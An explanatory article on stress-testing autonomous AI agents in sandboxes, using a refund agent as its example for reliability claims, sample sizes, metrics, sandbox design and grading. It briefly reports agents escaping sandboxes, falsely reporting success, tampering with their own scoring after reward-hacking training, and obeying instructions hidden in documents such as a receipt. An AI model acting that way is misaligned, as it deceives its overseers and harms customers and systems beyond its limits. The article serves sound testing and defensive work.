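# Sandbox stress-testing of autonomous AI agents: sample sizes and continuous testing during operation

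## Agents, sandboxes and what a test run can show

Sandbox stress-testing is a way to find out how an autonomous AI agent behaves before it gets real work. Engineers place the agent in a closed copy of the environment it will work in, set it tasks, some of them deliberately hard, and record what happens. Testing continues after release because the agent's software, the cases it handles and the habits of the people who oversee it keep changing.

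An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database, a browser or a payment system. It is built around a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the tools and the code that joins them to the model "scaffolding". They list customer service among the jobs for which developers have built agents. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the model and its surrounding software together as the thing being tested. If either one changes, earlier results may no longer hold.

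An online shop might use a customer-service agent to issue refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks the customer's identity, calculates the refund and sends an instruction to the payment system. It handles 20,000 cases a month, and the shop will accept a serious error, such as paying money to the wrong account, in at most 1 case in 1,000. That limit allows up to 20 serious errors a month, or 240 a year. The shop also employs a human overseer, who reviews, approves or can stop the agent's actions. If the agent is exactly at the limit, 999 of every 1,000 cases the overseer sees contain no serious error, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

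### Why identical runs end differently

A run is one complete attempt by the agent at one task. It produces a transcript, which records every message and tool call, and an outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. The transcript can contradict the outcome. For example, the agent might write "Your refund is on its way" when the payment system holds no refund instruction.

One run is weak evidence of how the next will go. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave language models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, including order changes and refunds. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest single-attempt success rate, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but passed only 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time. If Claude Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance on every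 task, it would have passed almost none of them all 20 times (0.665 to the twentieth power is about 0.03%), so there must be many tasks that it nearly always gets right and others that it gets right only some of the time.

The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same request should always produce the same answer.

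In practice it doesn't, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the reason to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds. The server's load can therefore change the probabilities very slightly, enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The company's researchers sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

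Arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size can remove this particular cause. With them, all 1,000 answers came out identical, though in a separate speed test the best version took 42 seconds and the ordinary software took 26. A shop that rents its model over the internet can't install such routines itself. They also wouldn't make its agent reliable, because an agent that always answers the same request in the same way will also repeat its mistakes. Always choosing the most likely token can even lower an agent's success rate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs with agents that repair software. One of the models solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature but 20.4% at temperature zero, with the same scaffolding.

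The agent's surroundings also vary. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task wording, tool errors, slow responses and the rules for time-outs and retries among the sources of variation, and notes that most benchmarks don't measure them. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model scored 6 percentage points higher on the same programming tasks with unlimited computing resources than under strict limits, partly because fewer runs crashed and partly because the agent could try methods that needed more resources. The engineers also noticed that pass rates drifted with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they didn't measure the drift.

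Small differences then build up, because each step of a run starts from what the earlier steps produced. Bjarnason and colleagues describe an example from a task in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked inside a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

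Small error rates add up over long tasks. If the refund agent takes ten steps and each goes right 99% of the time, all ten go right in only about 90% of runs, assuming that errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one. Keeping the error rate for whole runs below 1 in 1,000 would require each step to fail no more than about once in 10,000 times. Real agents sometimes notice and correct mistakes, so the estimate is too pessimistic in that respect, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely.

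How much of this variation a tester sees depends on the tasks. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks include downloading a file before its link expires, found much less of it. Of 733 pairings of a model with a task, each run up to three times, 86.6% gave the same result in every repeat. Most of the disagreement came from a few tasks where timing was decisive. These results suggest that not every agent is highly unpredictable, but they give the shop little reassurance about rare, serious errors. An agent that makes such an error once in 1,000 attempts would get through three runs without one 99.7% of the time, so agreement across three runs can't distinguish it from an agent that never errs.

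A steady average can also mislead. Two runs of the same agent on the same tasks can have nearly equal success rates but differ in which tasks succeed, as *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) observes of agents that work through websites. The shop's monthly error count could likewise stay the same even if nobody could predict which customer would be affected next.

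### What a sandbox is

A sandbox makes it possible to collect thousands of such runs without using real money. It is a contained, recorded test environment in which an agent's actions cannot reach real systems or people. For the refund agent, it might include an order database full of invented customers, a payment system that logs instructions but moves no money, and a second language model that plays the customer. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) requires a sandbox to have isolation, monitoring, a means of intervening, and a preserved record of what happened.

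Benchmarks, simulators and regulatory sandboxes are easily confused with the sandboxes used to test agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems, and it may or may not run inside a sandbox. A simulator imitates some part of the world but does not necessarily confine the agent or keep usable evidence. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which an authority supervises a limited trial of a product. The European Union's AI Act provides for such trials, which can produce useful paperwork without any technical test of the agent.

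Sandboxes are designed to contain agents, but containment can fail. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite cyber-security tests in which agents affected real systems after getting past the barriers or using a connection that someone had left open.

A good sandbox lets the tester judge a run by its outcome, which matters because failures are often easy to miss. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly, after valid tool calls that changed the records. Some agents updated the wrong record and reported success, so a tester who read only the closing message would have passed them.

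### Ordinary cases and stress conditions

There are two ways to spend runs in a sandbox, and they answer different questions.

To estimate how often the agent fails, the tester needs cases like those the agent will meet in use. The operational profile is the mix of those cases, with the frequency of each kind, such as simple returns, partial refunds and disputes over lost parcels. The tester draws cases at random from that mix and divides the number of serious errors by the number of runs. A small sample will often miss rare errors. If the refund agent made serious errors at exactly the permitted rate, 100 ordinary cases would contain none about nine times in ten. The number of runs needed to support a claim rises quickly as the permitted rate falls.

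To learn what can go wrong, the tester adds stress conditions to a run. These are deliberate difficulties, such as a failing tool, a reworded request or a hostile document. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried several on 15 models. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed date formats and field names, and gave each instruction in five paraphrases. Most of the models handled broken tools and altered formats well, but many did poorly with the paraphrases. This is odd, because writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" does not make the task harder. The tests covered only accidental difficulties, not attacks by a hostile party.

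An agent's failure rate under stress can be much higher than its failure rate in use. Suppose the payment system times out in 1 real case in 2,000, and the agent sometimes responds by paying twice. Testers force a time-out in every run and see a double payment in 2 runs out of 100, which is 20 times the shop's limit. In use, the agent would pay twice after a time-out in only 1 case in 100,000, or about once in five months.

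Stress tests can also underestimate the number of serious errors. Suppose that refunds on discounted orders make up a tenth of all cases, that the agent gets 2 in 100 of these refunds seriously wrong, and that no tester thought discounts were worth stress-testing. This fault alone would produce 40 serious errors a month, twice the limit, and the stress tests would miss it.

Converting a stress result into a rate in use requires knowing how often the difficulty occurs in real work and whether the artificial version affects the agent as the real one would. Both can be uncertain, and the frequency can rise suddenly. If the payment provider broke down for a day and every case met a time-out, the same agent would make about 13 double payments that day. A monthly average would not show this, which is a good reason to run the stress test even when the difficulty seems to add very little to the monthly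 rate.

Benchmark scores need the same caution. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 failed in 33.5% of attempts, and a wrong change to the records was the main fault in 2.0% of those failures, or roughly 7 in every 1,000 attempts. This does not mean that a refund agent built on the model will necessarily exceed the shop's limit sevenfold, because the benchmark's tasks are deliberately difficult, not every wrong change is serious, and some failures in other categories may be. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules in simulated customer service. Both results are reasons to look closely at wrong payments, but neither is an estimate of how often they would affect this shop's customers.

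Raw counts of incidents are weaker still. Pan and colleagues insist that a count can become a rate only if the exposure is also recorded, meaning the number of cases, hours or miles in which a failure could have happened. In their example of self-driving cars, manufacturers rank differently by total dropouts from autonomous mode than by dropouts per mile. Likewise, twelve errors found by a diligent stress-tester don't show how often an agent fails unless we also know how many runs there were and how hard the tester had made them.

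The same paper recommends testing representative conditions first and then probing the boundaries where failures become more likely or more serious. For the refund agent, the shop first states its claim, including what counts as a serious error and on which mix of cases, so that it can't choose the definition after seeing the results. It then builds the sandbox and the stress conditions, and does enough runs to support the claim. Next it checks whether the results carry over to real customers and real payment systems, which the sandbox only imitates. It releases the agent in stages, with more cases or larger sums at each step, and keeps testing both the agent and its overseers from then on.

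## Stating the reliability claim before testing

"The agent is 99.9% reliable" is not a claim that a test can refute. It leaves open what counts as a failure, whether the figure applies to cases, steps or hours, and which customers it covers. A testable version for the refund agent could read:

> The agent makes a serious error in at most 1 in 1,000 refund cases, with 95% confidence, on the mix of cases the shop received from September to November. A serious error is a payment to the wrong account, a refund paid twice, or a refund more than $50 off the correct amount. The claim covers one version of the model, prompt, tools and payment permissions, and stops applying when any of them changes.

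If the shop leaves out any of these parts, two honest testers can examine the same agent and reach opposite verdicts.

### The parts of the claim

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet apply to AI agents in general, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, the range of tasks is open-ended, and the conditions keep changing. A refund agent is an easier case because it does one job and the shop has records of past requests.

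The shop also has to decide what counts as a serious error before it sees the results. Suppose a customer offers an order number unprompted, and the agent skips the identity check and pays the right person. The shop loses nothing, but a thief who guessed an order number could use the same shortcut. The shop can count this as a serious error or track it separately. The definition of failure can also change how agents rank. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a set of agent tests, normally counts a score of 0.75 as a pass. Raising the mark to 0.90 gave a ranking of models that had a correlation of 0.74 with the original, which means that roughly one pair of models in eight swapped order.

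The unit matters because the same number can allow far more failures in one unit than in another. Aviation regulators set their target per hour, at one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, because the danger lasts as long as the flight. A refund agent can do harm in each case it handles, so its limit should be per case. The same limit per step would be much looser, because small error rates add up over the steps in a case.

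The confidence level limits how often an agent that is worse than the claimed rate can pass the test. At 95%, such an agent should pass no more than 1 time in 20.

The configuration has to include more than the model's name. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, identify a deployed agent by its model version, the surrounding software and its settings, the list of tools, the credentials, the hosting environment, the person accountable for it and the date. The same product poses different risks with read-only access than with permission to pay out money, so a vendor's test of the product can't replace a test of the configuration the shop runs.

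### From a tolerable loss to a maximum rate

The limit of 1 in 1,000 should come from what the shop can afford to lose. Suppose a serious error costs it $150 on average, counting money it never recovers and staff time, and it will accept losses of $3,000 a month. It can then afford 20 errors a month, and 20 errors in 20,000 cases is 1 in 1,000. In general:

maximum rate = tolerable loss ÷ (number of cases × average loss per error)

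The formula includes the number of cases, so the answer changes with the season. If a holiday sale brings 60,000 cases in a month, an agent exactly at the limit will cost the shop $9,000. The shop must either accept larger losses in busy months or tighten the limit to 1 in 3,000.

An average loss also works badly when some failures are far more expensive than others. If the agent could reveal one customer's bank details to another, and each leak cost $30,000, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost the shop $600,000 a month. Keeping the expected cost of leaks to $1,500 a month would require a rate of 1 in 400,000, or about one leak every 20 months. Leaks therefore need a separate claim with its own limit. Even then, the shop would pay the $30,000 all at once, so it should check that it can afford a single leak as well as the monthly average.

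### Writing down the mix of cases

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why a reliability claim should state the mix of inputs, using the example of software that recognizes 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy for a random German cat or dog is 90.7%.

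The term "operational design domain" comes from self-driving cars and means the range of conditions in which a system should work. Wiesbrock's method turns this range into an operational profile by attaching probabilities to it. The modeller lists the features that distinguish one case from another, divides each feature into classes, and records how common each class is and how the features depend on each other. A program can then draw random test cases with the right frequencies.

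For the refund agent, most of the numbers can come from the shop's records. Suppose partial refunds make up 20% of cases and discounted orders 10%. If the two were unrelated, 2% of cases would be partial refunds on discounted orders. But suppose the records show that 30% of partial refunds involve a discount, compared with 5% of all other cases. The true share is then 6%, and a tester who ignored the connection would sample these cases at only a third of their real rate. The test could then miss a serious problem if discounts confuse the agent.

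Listing every such dependency by hand soon becomes unmanageable. In Wiesbrock's system, people enter only the overall frequencies and some simple rules for the dependencies, and an algorithm computes the remaining probabilities. The worked example models the weather, tracks and signals for an automatic train, not a language-model agent. Wiesbrock suggests subdividing the cases until the system fails about equally often throughout each class, but admits that nobody can fully do this in practice. A rough profile is still better than testing equal numbers of every kind of case.

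A shop that has already tested equal numbers of runs in each class doesn't have to start again. It can weight each class's failure rate by how common the class is, though the result will be less certain if a common class had only a few runs.

Even a representative average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Wiesbrock describes a train that may fail to detect at most 1 in 100 million people on the tracks. It could meet that limit on average while missing dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows, because it almost never misses light-skinned people. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers write in a second language, and the agent makes a serious error in 1 in 100 of their cases, against 1 in 2,000 for everyone else. Its overall rate would be 0.98 in 1,000, just inside the limit, but the second-language customers would face ten times the permitted rate. If the shop finds this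 unacceptable, it needs a separate claim for these customers, with test cases drawn only from them.

Records of past cases show what customers asked of the shop's human staff, but fraudsters may behave differently once they learn that software issues the refunds. The profile should therefore include a date.

### Why one success score is not enough

Agent developers often report two measures of repeated success. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

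pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 90% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in eight runs, but it would succeed in all eight only about 43% of the time.

Testers can estimate both measures for any k up to the number of runs they have made. For pass^k, they take every group of k runs and find the share in which all succeeded, a method that *WRIT* (2026) attributes to Yao and colleagues. If nine of ten runs succeeded, 36 of the 45 pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 80%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the matching method for pass@k, which counts groups with at least one success. All 45 pairs contain at least one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

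Pass@k is useful when failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer can run a coding agent eight times and keep the version that passes the tests, but a shop can't do the same with refunds an agent has already issued. The choice of measure can also reverse the order of two models. Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%, and second on pass^20, with 46.9%.

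*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that the simple formulas fail when runs share something, such as task difficulty, that makes them succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the rest. Its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is 58% rather than the 43% given by the simple formula.

Pass^k is too coarse to settle the shop's claim. A clumsy apology and a payment to a stranger count as equal failures unless the tester separates them. Even if only serious errors counted, an agent exactly at the limit would score 98.0% on pass^20, and one ten times safer would score 99.8%.

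### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure what a success rate leaves out. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, they chose four dimensions of reliability and twelve metrics to measure them. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
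| | Action mix | Whether repeated runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady time, cost and computing use are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompts | The same ratio after rewording the instructions |
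| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a breach of the rules |
| | Harm severity | How mild the breaches are when they happen |

The outcome-consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. A task scores 0 at a success rate of 0.5, 0.36 at 0.8, and 1 at either 0 or 1, because an agent that always fails is also consistent. An agent that always solves the same 60% of its tasks and always fails the rest therefore scores 1, while one that solves every task 60% of the time has the same accuracy but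 scores 0.04. The first agent is much easier to manage, because the shop can find the tasks it fails and send them to a person.

An early version of the paper had a mistake in this formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that every task without a unanimous result scored zero, and that the team corrected the metric after four readers noticed. The corrected score is still slightly too high when there are few runs. With five runs, an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.2 on average rather than 0, because chance alone moves the share of successes in each set of five away from half.

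The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but the researchers excluded 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. Each model attempted every task five times under ordinary conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with failing tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions. Agents rated their own confidence after each task, and another language model judged whether they had broken the rules.

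Over those two years, reliability rose much less than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On the tracker's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA the models got no better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their correct ones. Repeated runs tended to use similar actions in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

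The range is narrow partly because of how the score works. Robustness scores on the leaderboard were already between 0.84 and 0.99, which left little room for improvement. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it failed so regularly, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55. But the finding that accurate agents can still be erratic doesn't depend on these scoring effects, and later results from Li and colleagues support it.

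The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst harm comes from rare events, which an average would hide. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still get a high average. They recommend treating safety as a hard requirement instead. Their separate safety score has some of the same weakness, since it multiplies the frequency of breaches by their average severity and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that committed a breach of the highest severity in 1 task in 1,000, and no others, would score 0.999.

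The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of real work, that they tried only one scaffold on each, and that the model judging safety can be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks make only 130 runs, too few for the shop to detect an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

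Better accuracy could eventually make these distinctions unimportant. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the study's earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for this to happen. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level, but they call their findings tentative.

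### Matching the tests to the agent's autonomy

In a working draft, Hsu and colleagues propose a profile for banks and other financial firms that use AI agents. Each agent gets a written claim that it works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for listed actions and under listed controls. A firm could fill in every part of this claim and still run the wrong tests, because the dangerous failures depend on how much the agent does alone. The profile therefore also gives firms a way to choose the tests.

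The scale of autonomy runs from T0, where the system only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval. The refund agent could sit at any of the top three levels:

- At T2, the overseer approves every refund. The test must show that the approvals are real, using records of how long they took and how often the overseer changed or rejected a refund. If the overseer approves everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3 whatever its settings say.
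- At T3, the agent handles cases itself and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a listed hazard. Testers check whether it asks at the right moments and how long a person takes to get proper control of the case.
- At T4, nobody approves refunds in advance. Testers check that the software blocks refunds outside the agreed limits and that the agent stops safely when it can't continue.

The setting determines what the test environment must contain, including the data, the customers, the applicable laws and the consequences of a failure. The list of actions shows which tool calls to examine most closely. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo, and count moving money as irreversible. The claim also lists what the agent must not do. In one example from Hsu and colleagues, an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime may read case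 files and recommend a decision, but may not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. That claim lasts for one month, or until the model, tools, controls or types of crime covered change materially.

The proposal also sets minimum conditions that an agent must meet however good its average performance is. For example, the alert-reviewing agent must never try to contact a customer during testing. How much meeting such a condition proves depends on the number of runs, which Hsu and colleagues leave as an open question.

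## Building the sandbox and the stress conditions

Testing whether an agent obeys a rule never to contact customers is of little use if the agent has no way to contact them. The sandbox needs a working email tool that records every message without delivering it. Likewise, the refund agent must be able to issue a simulated refund to the wrong account without moving any money.

### The eight parts

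Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox by eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). Their example is a warehouse robot, but the scheme also fits the refund agent well.

| Part | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The version of the model, prompt, tools and payment permissions named in the claim |
| E | Environment | Invented customers and orders, the refund policy, a payment system that moves no money |
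| B | Boundary | A block on all network traffic except requests to the language model |
| C | Conditions the tester can vary | Kind of refund, customer's wording, tool failures, forged documents |
| M | Monitoring | Logs of every message, tool call and database change |
| I | Means of intervening | A switch that cuts off the tools and ends the run |
| A | Preserved evidence | Transcripts, the database before and after, software versions, grades |
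| R | Residual risk | Whatever the tests left out or the boundary might still let through |

Singh and colleagues distinguish the conditions a sandbox can produce from those the tester ran. If the payment system can simulate a time-out but no run included one, time-outs belong under residual risk.

### Isolating files, network and credentials

Building a sandbox starts with isolating it, because each later step gives the agent more to misuse. Every run gets its own copy of the files, usually inside a container, a package of software that runs separately from the rest of the computer. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. That risk is probably acceptable for an agent that only calls four or five fixed tools, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs needs stronger isolation.

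Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out network practices for outside organizations that test its models' hacking skills. The sandbox should have no internet access by default. Its only outside connection should go to the model, the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox, and the tester should check all this before every evaluation. Anthropic doesn't ask this of ordinary customers, but a shop can copy most of these practices with few resources.

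The sandbox should use test keys that work nowhere else. If someone leaves a real payment key in a settings file and the network is open, the agent can send real money while doing exactly what the test asked. Customer records should be invented, since copies of real ones would put real people's names and addresses into the transcripts. Invented records tend to be too tidy, so the tester should add duplicate accounts, misspelled names and orders with two discount codes.

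### Choosing the tools

The tester can run a tool's real software inside the sandbox, write a scripted stand-in, or have a second language model imitate the tool.

Running the real software makes the sandbox most realistic. The shop's own order system, running in a container, will produce the same error messages and odd restrictions as the live one, such as blocking refunds while an employee has the order open. But this option is slow to set up and reset, and the most dangerous, because software built for live use may still try to email customers or call outside services. The shop can't copy its payment provider's system this way unless the provider supplies the software.

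A scripted stand-in is a small program that returns prepared answers. It is fast and cheap to run, can be made to fail on command and affects nothing outside the sandbox, but it can answer only the requests its author expected. It also has to keep track of what has happened. If the agent issues a refund and then looks up the payment, the stand-in must show the refund. Otherwise the agent may issue it again, and the tester will blame the agent for a fault in the sandbox. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, add that a stand-in should reproduce how the real tool's description affects the agent's reasoning. Language models choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, so a stand-in with a clearer description than the real tool's could make the agent look better than it is.

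A language model can simulate responses to almost any tool call, even for a tool that nobody has built, which makes it useful for dangerous tests. Anthropic used one to answer every tool call from a model that it had deliberately trained to misbehave. The misbehaving model broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies without affecting any real system. Simulation adds expense, since 3,000 runs with ten tool calls each need 30,000 extra model responses. The responses can also be inconsistent, such as confirming a refund at one step and denying it three steps later.

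A sensible sandbox for the shop would combine its real order software, a scripted payment system and a language model playing the customer. The payment system should be scripted because the shop's claim depends on exact amounts and accounts, while a customer can be vague or inconsistent without spoiling the test.

### Resetting, recording and stopping

Each run should begin from the same state. If one run refunds an order and nobody restores the database, the order will already be refunded in the next run, which changes the right response. The reset also has to cover the inbox, any memory the agent keeps, and the clock. With a 30-day return window, an order placed on October 1 qualifies for a refund on October 20 but not on November 20, so a test that expects a refund but uses the real date will start to fail even if the agent hasn't changed.

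Huo and colleagues list four things to record at each step: the model's reasoning, the response it proposes, the action it takes and the result it gets back. The log should cover the whole sequence because a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50. It should also include the tester's interference, since a double payment after a forced time-out would otherwise look unprovoked. The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later change.

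The stop has to work even when the agent is malfunctioning. Singh and colleagues warn that a software stop for a robot gives no independent protection if it waits in the same blocked queue as the robot's other commands. A stop message that the refund agent reads only after finishing its current step has the same weakness. It is safer to cut off the payment tool from outside the agent and then end the agent's process.

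The tester should trigger the stop in the middle of a run, measure how long the agent takes to stop, and check the state it leaves behind. If the agent stops after paying for an order but before marking it as paid, whoever takes over may pay again.

### Grading the result and the path

The grader first compares the final state with an answer key. The right account should have received the right amount exactly once, and nothing else should have changed. Without that last condition, which is easy to forget, an agent could pass even if it also cancelled somebody else's order.

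An agent can reach the correct final state by a bad path, for example by opening ten strangers' records before finding the right one. The grader therefore also checks the transcript against rules, such as no payment before the identity check and no second payment instruction while the first is pending. These rules shouldn't specify every step in sequence. The agent may read the policy before or after it looks up the order, and Huo and colleagues stress that checks must allow such harmless variation.

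Graders make mistakes too, and when failures are rare, those mistakes can outnumber the real failures. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 1 run in 1,000, and an automatic grader misses one error in ten and wrongly flags 1 correct run in 200. In 10,000 runs it will catch 9 of the 10 errors and raise about 50 false alarms, so the measured rate will be 5.9 in 1,000, almost six times the true one. A person can remove the false alarms by reading the 59 flagged runs. Finding the missed error is harder, because reading 500 of the other runs at random would find it only about 5% of the time. A more efficient way to measure the grader's miss rate is to insert known errors into a few hundred transcripts and count how many it catches.

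A faulty answer key does similar damage. If the key is wrong for 1 task in 50, a perfect agent will appear to fail 20 of 1,000 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues had to drop nearly half of the airline tasks in their benchmark because of such faults. The harm is greater if developers adjust the agent until it matches the key, because they then build the key's mistakes into the product.

Anthropic met this problem in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. In a review that began in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults that included broken tasks and rewards a model could win by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To study the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, this model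 attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Before that training, it had not misbehaved to the same degree. A team that only edits its agent's prompt after each test runs a much smaller risk, but its edits can still push the agent toward exploiting faults in the test.

Testers can also make a task impossible by accident. If an order is missing from the test database, for example, no refund can be correct, and the agent may start looking for a way around the problem. Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm beforehand that each task has a solution. A tester may still include impossible cases on purpose, as long as the answer key gives the right response. For the refund agent, that response is to pass the case to a person.

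### A catalogue of stress conditions

| Stress condition | Refund example | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Tool time-out | The payment system accepts a refund but never confirms it | The agent pays twice |
| Wrong tool response | The order lookup returns another customer's order | The agent pays a stranger |
| Changed data format | Amounts arrive in cents, so $45.00 appears as 4500 | The agent refunds $4,500 |
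| Reworded request | "The blue one never turned up" replaces "I want a refund for one missing item" | The agent refunds the whole order |
| Contradictory policies | One page allows returns for 30 days, another for 60 | The agent picks one without asking |
| Instructions hidden in a document | A receipt contains text telling the agent to use a new bank account | The agent obeys |
| Long task | A customer returns eight items over forty messages and changes her mind twice | The agent refunds an item she kept |
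| Fault at a handover between agents | The agent checking identity reports a failure, but the paying agent receives only the order number and amount | The paying agent issues the refund |

The timing of a failure can change what a stress condition tests. If the payment system times out before accepting a refund, the agent should try again, but if it times out afterwards, trying again pays the customer twice. The error message may be identical in both cases, so the agent should check the payment's status before trying again. The sandbox's stand-in for the payment system has to produce both kinds of timeout.

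Developers rarely run tests of this kind. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. They explain that the software for building agents seldom offers a way to inject faults. A team that writes its own stand-ins can easily add this feature.

Hidden instructions make the agent's task harder and are also a form of attack. A language model receives its orders and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can mistake text in a document for an order. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft patched it. The refund agent reads messages and attachments from strangers all day, so this condition should get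 more runs than most.

Long tasks are hard for an agent partly because the transcript fills with irrelevant text. Better instructions can help, but Huo and colleagues describe a study of 10,000 transcripts from programming agents in which agents did worse with a badly specified plan than with no plan. The shop should therefore also test its written refund procedure by running the same cases with and without it.

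Testing each agent separately can miss faults in the handover between them. In the last row of the table, both agents do their jobs correctly, but the information is lost between them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats failures that arise from interactions separately from those of individual agents. Huo and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,600 transcripts in which coordination breakdowns were as harmful as individual models' errors. To find handover faults, the tester has to run the whole chain of agents and drop, delay or alter the information passed between them.

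Running each case with and without the stress condition, while changing nothing else, helps trace any difference to that condition. Conditions can also be combined, but the eight conditions form 28 pairs, and running each pair 100 times would take 2,800 runs. The shop should therefore begin with pairs that are likely to occur together, such as a time-out during a long task. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted measure shows when a list of stress conditions is complete. Past complaints and near misses are probably the best source of additions.

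### A separate sandbox for attacks

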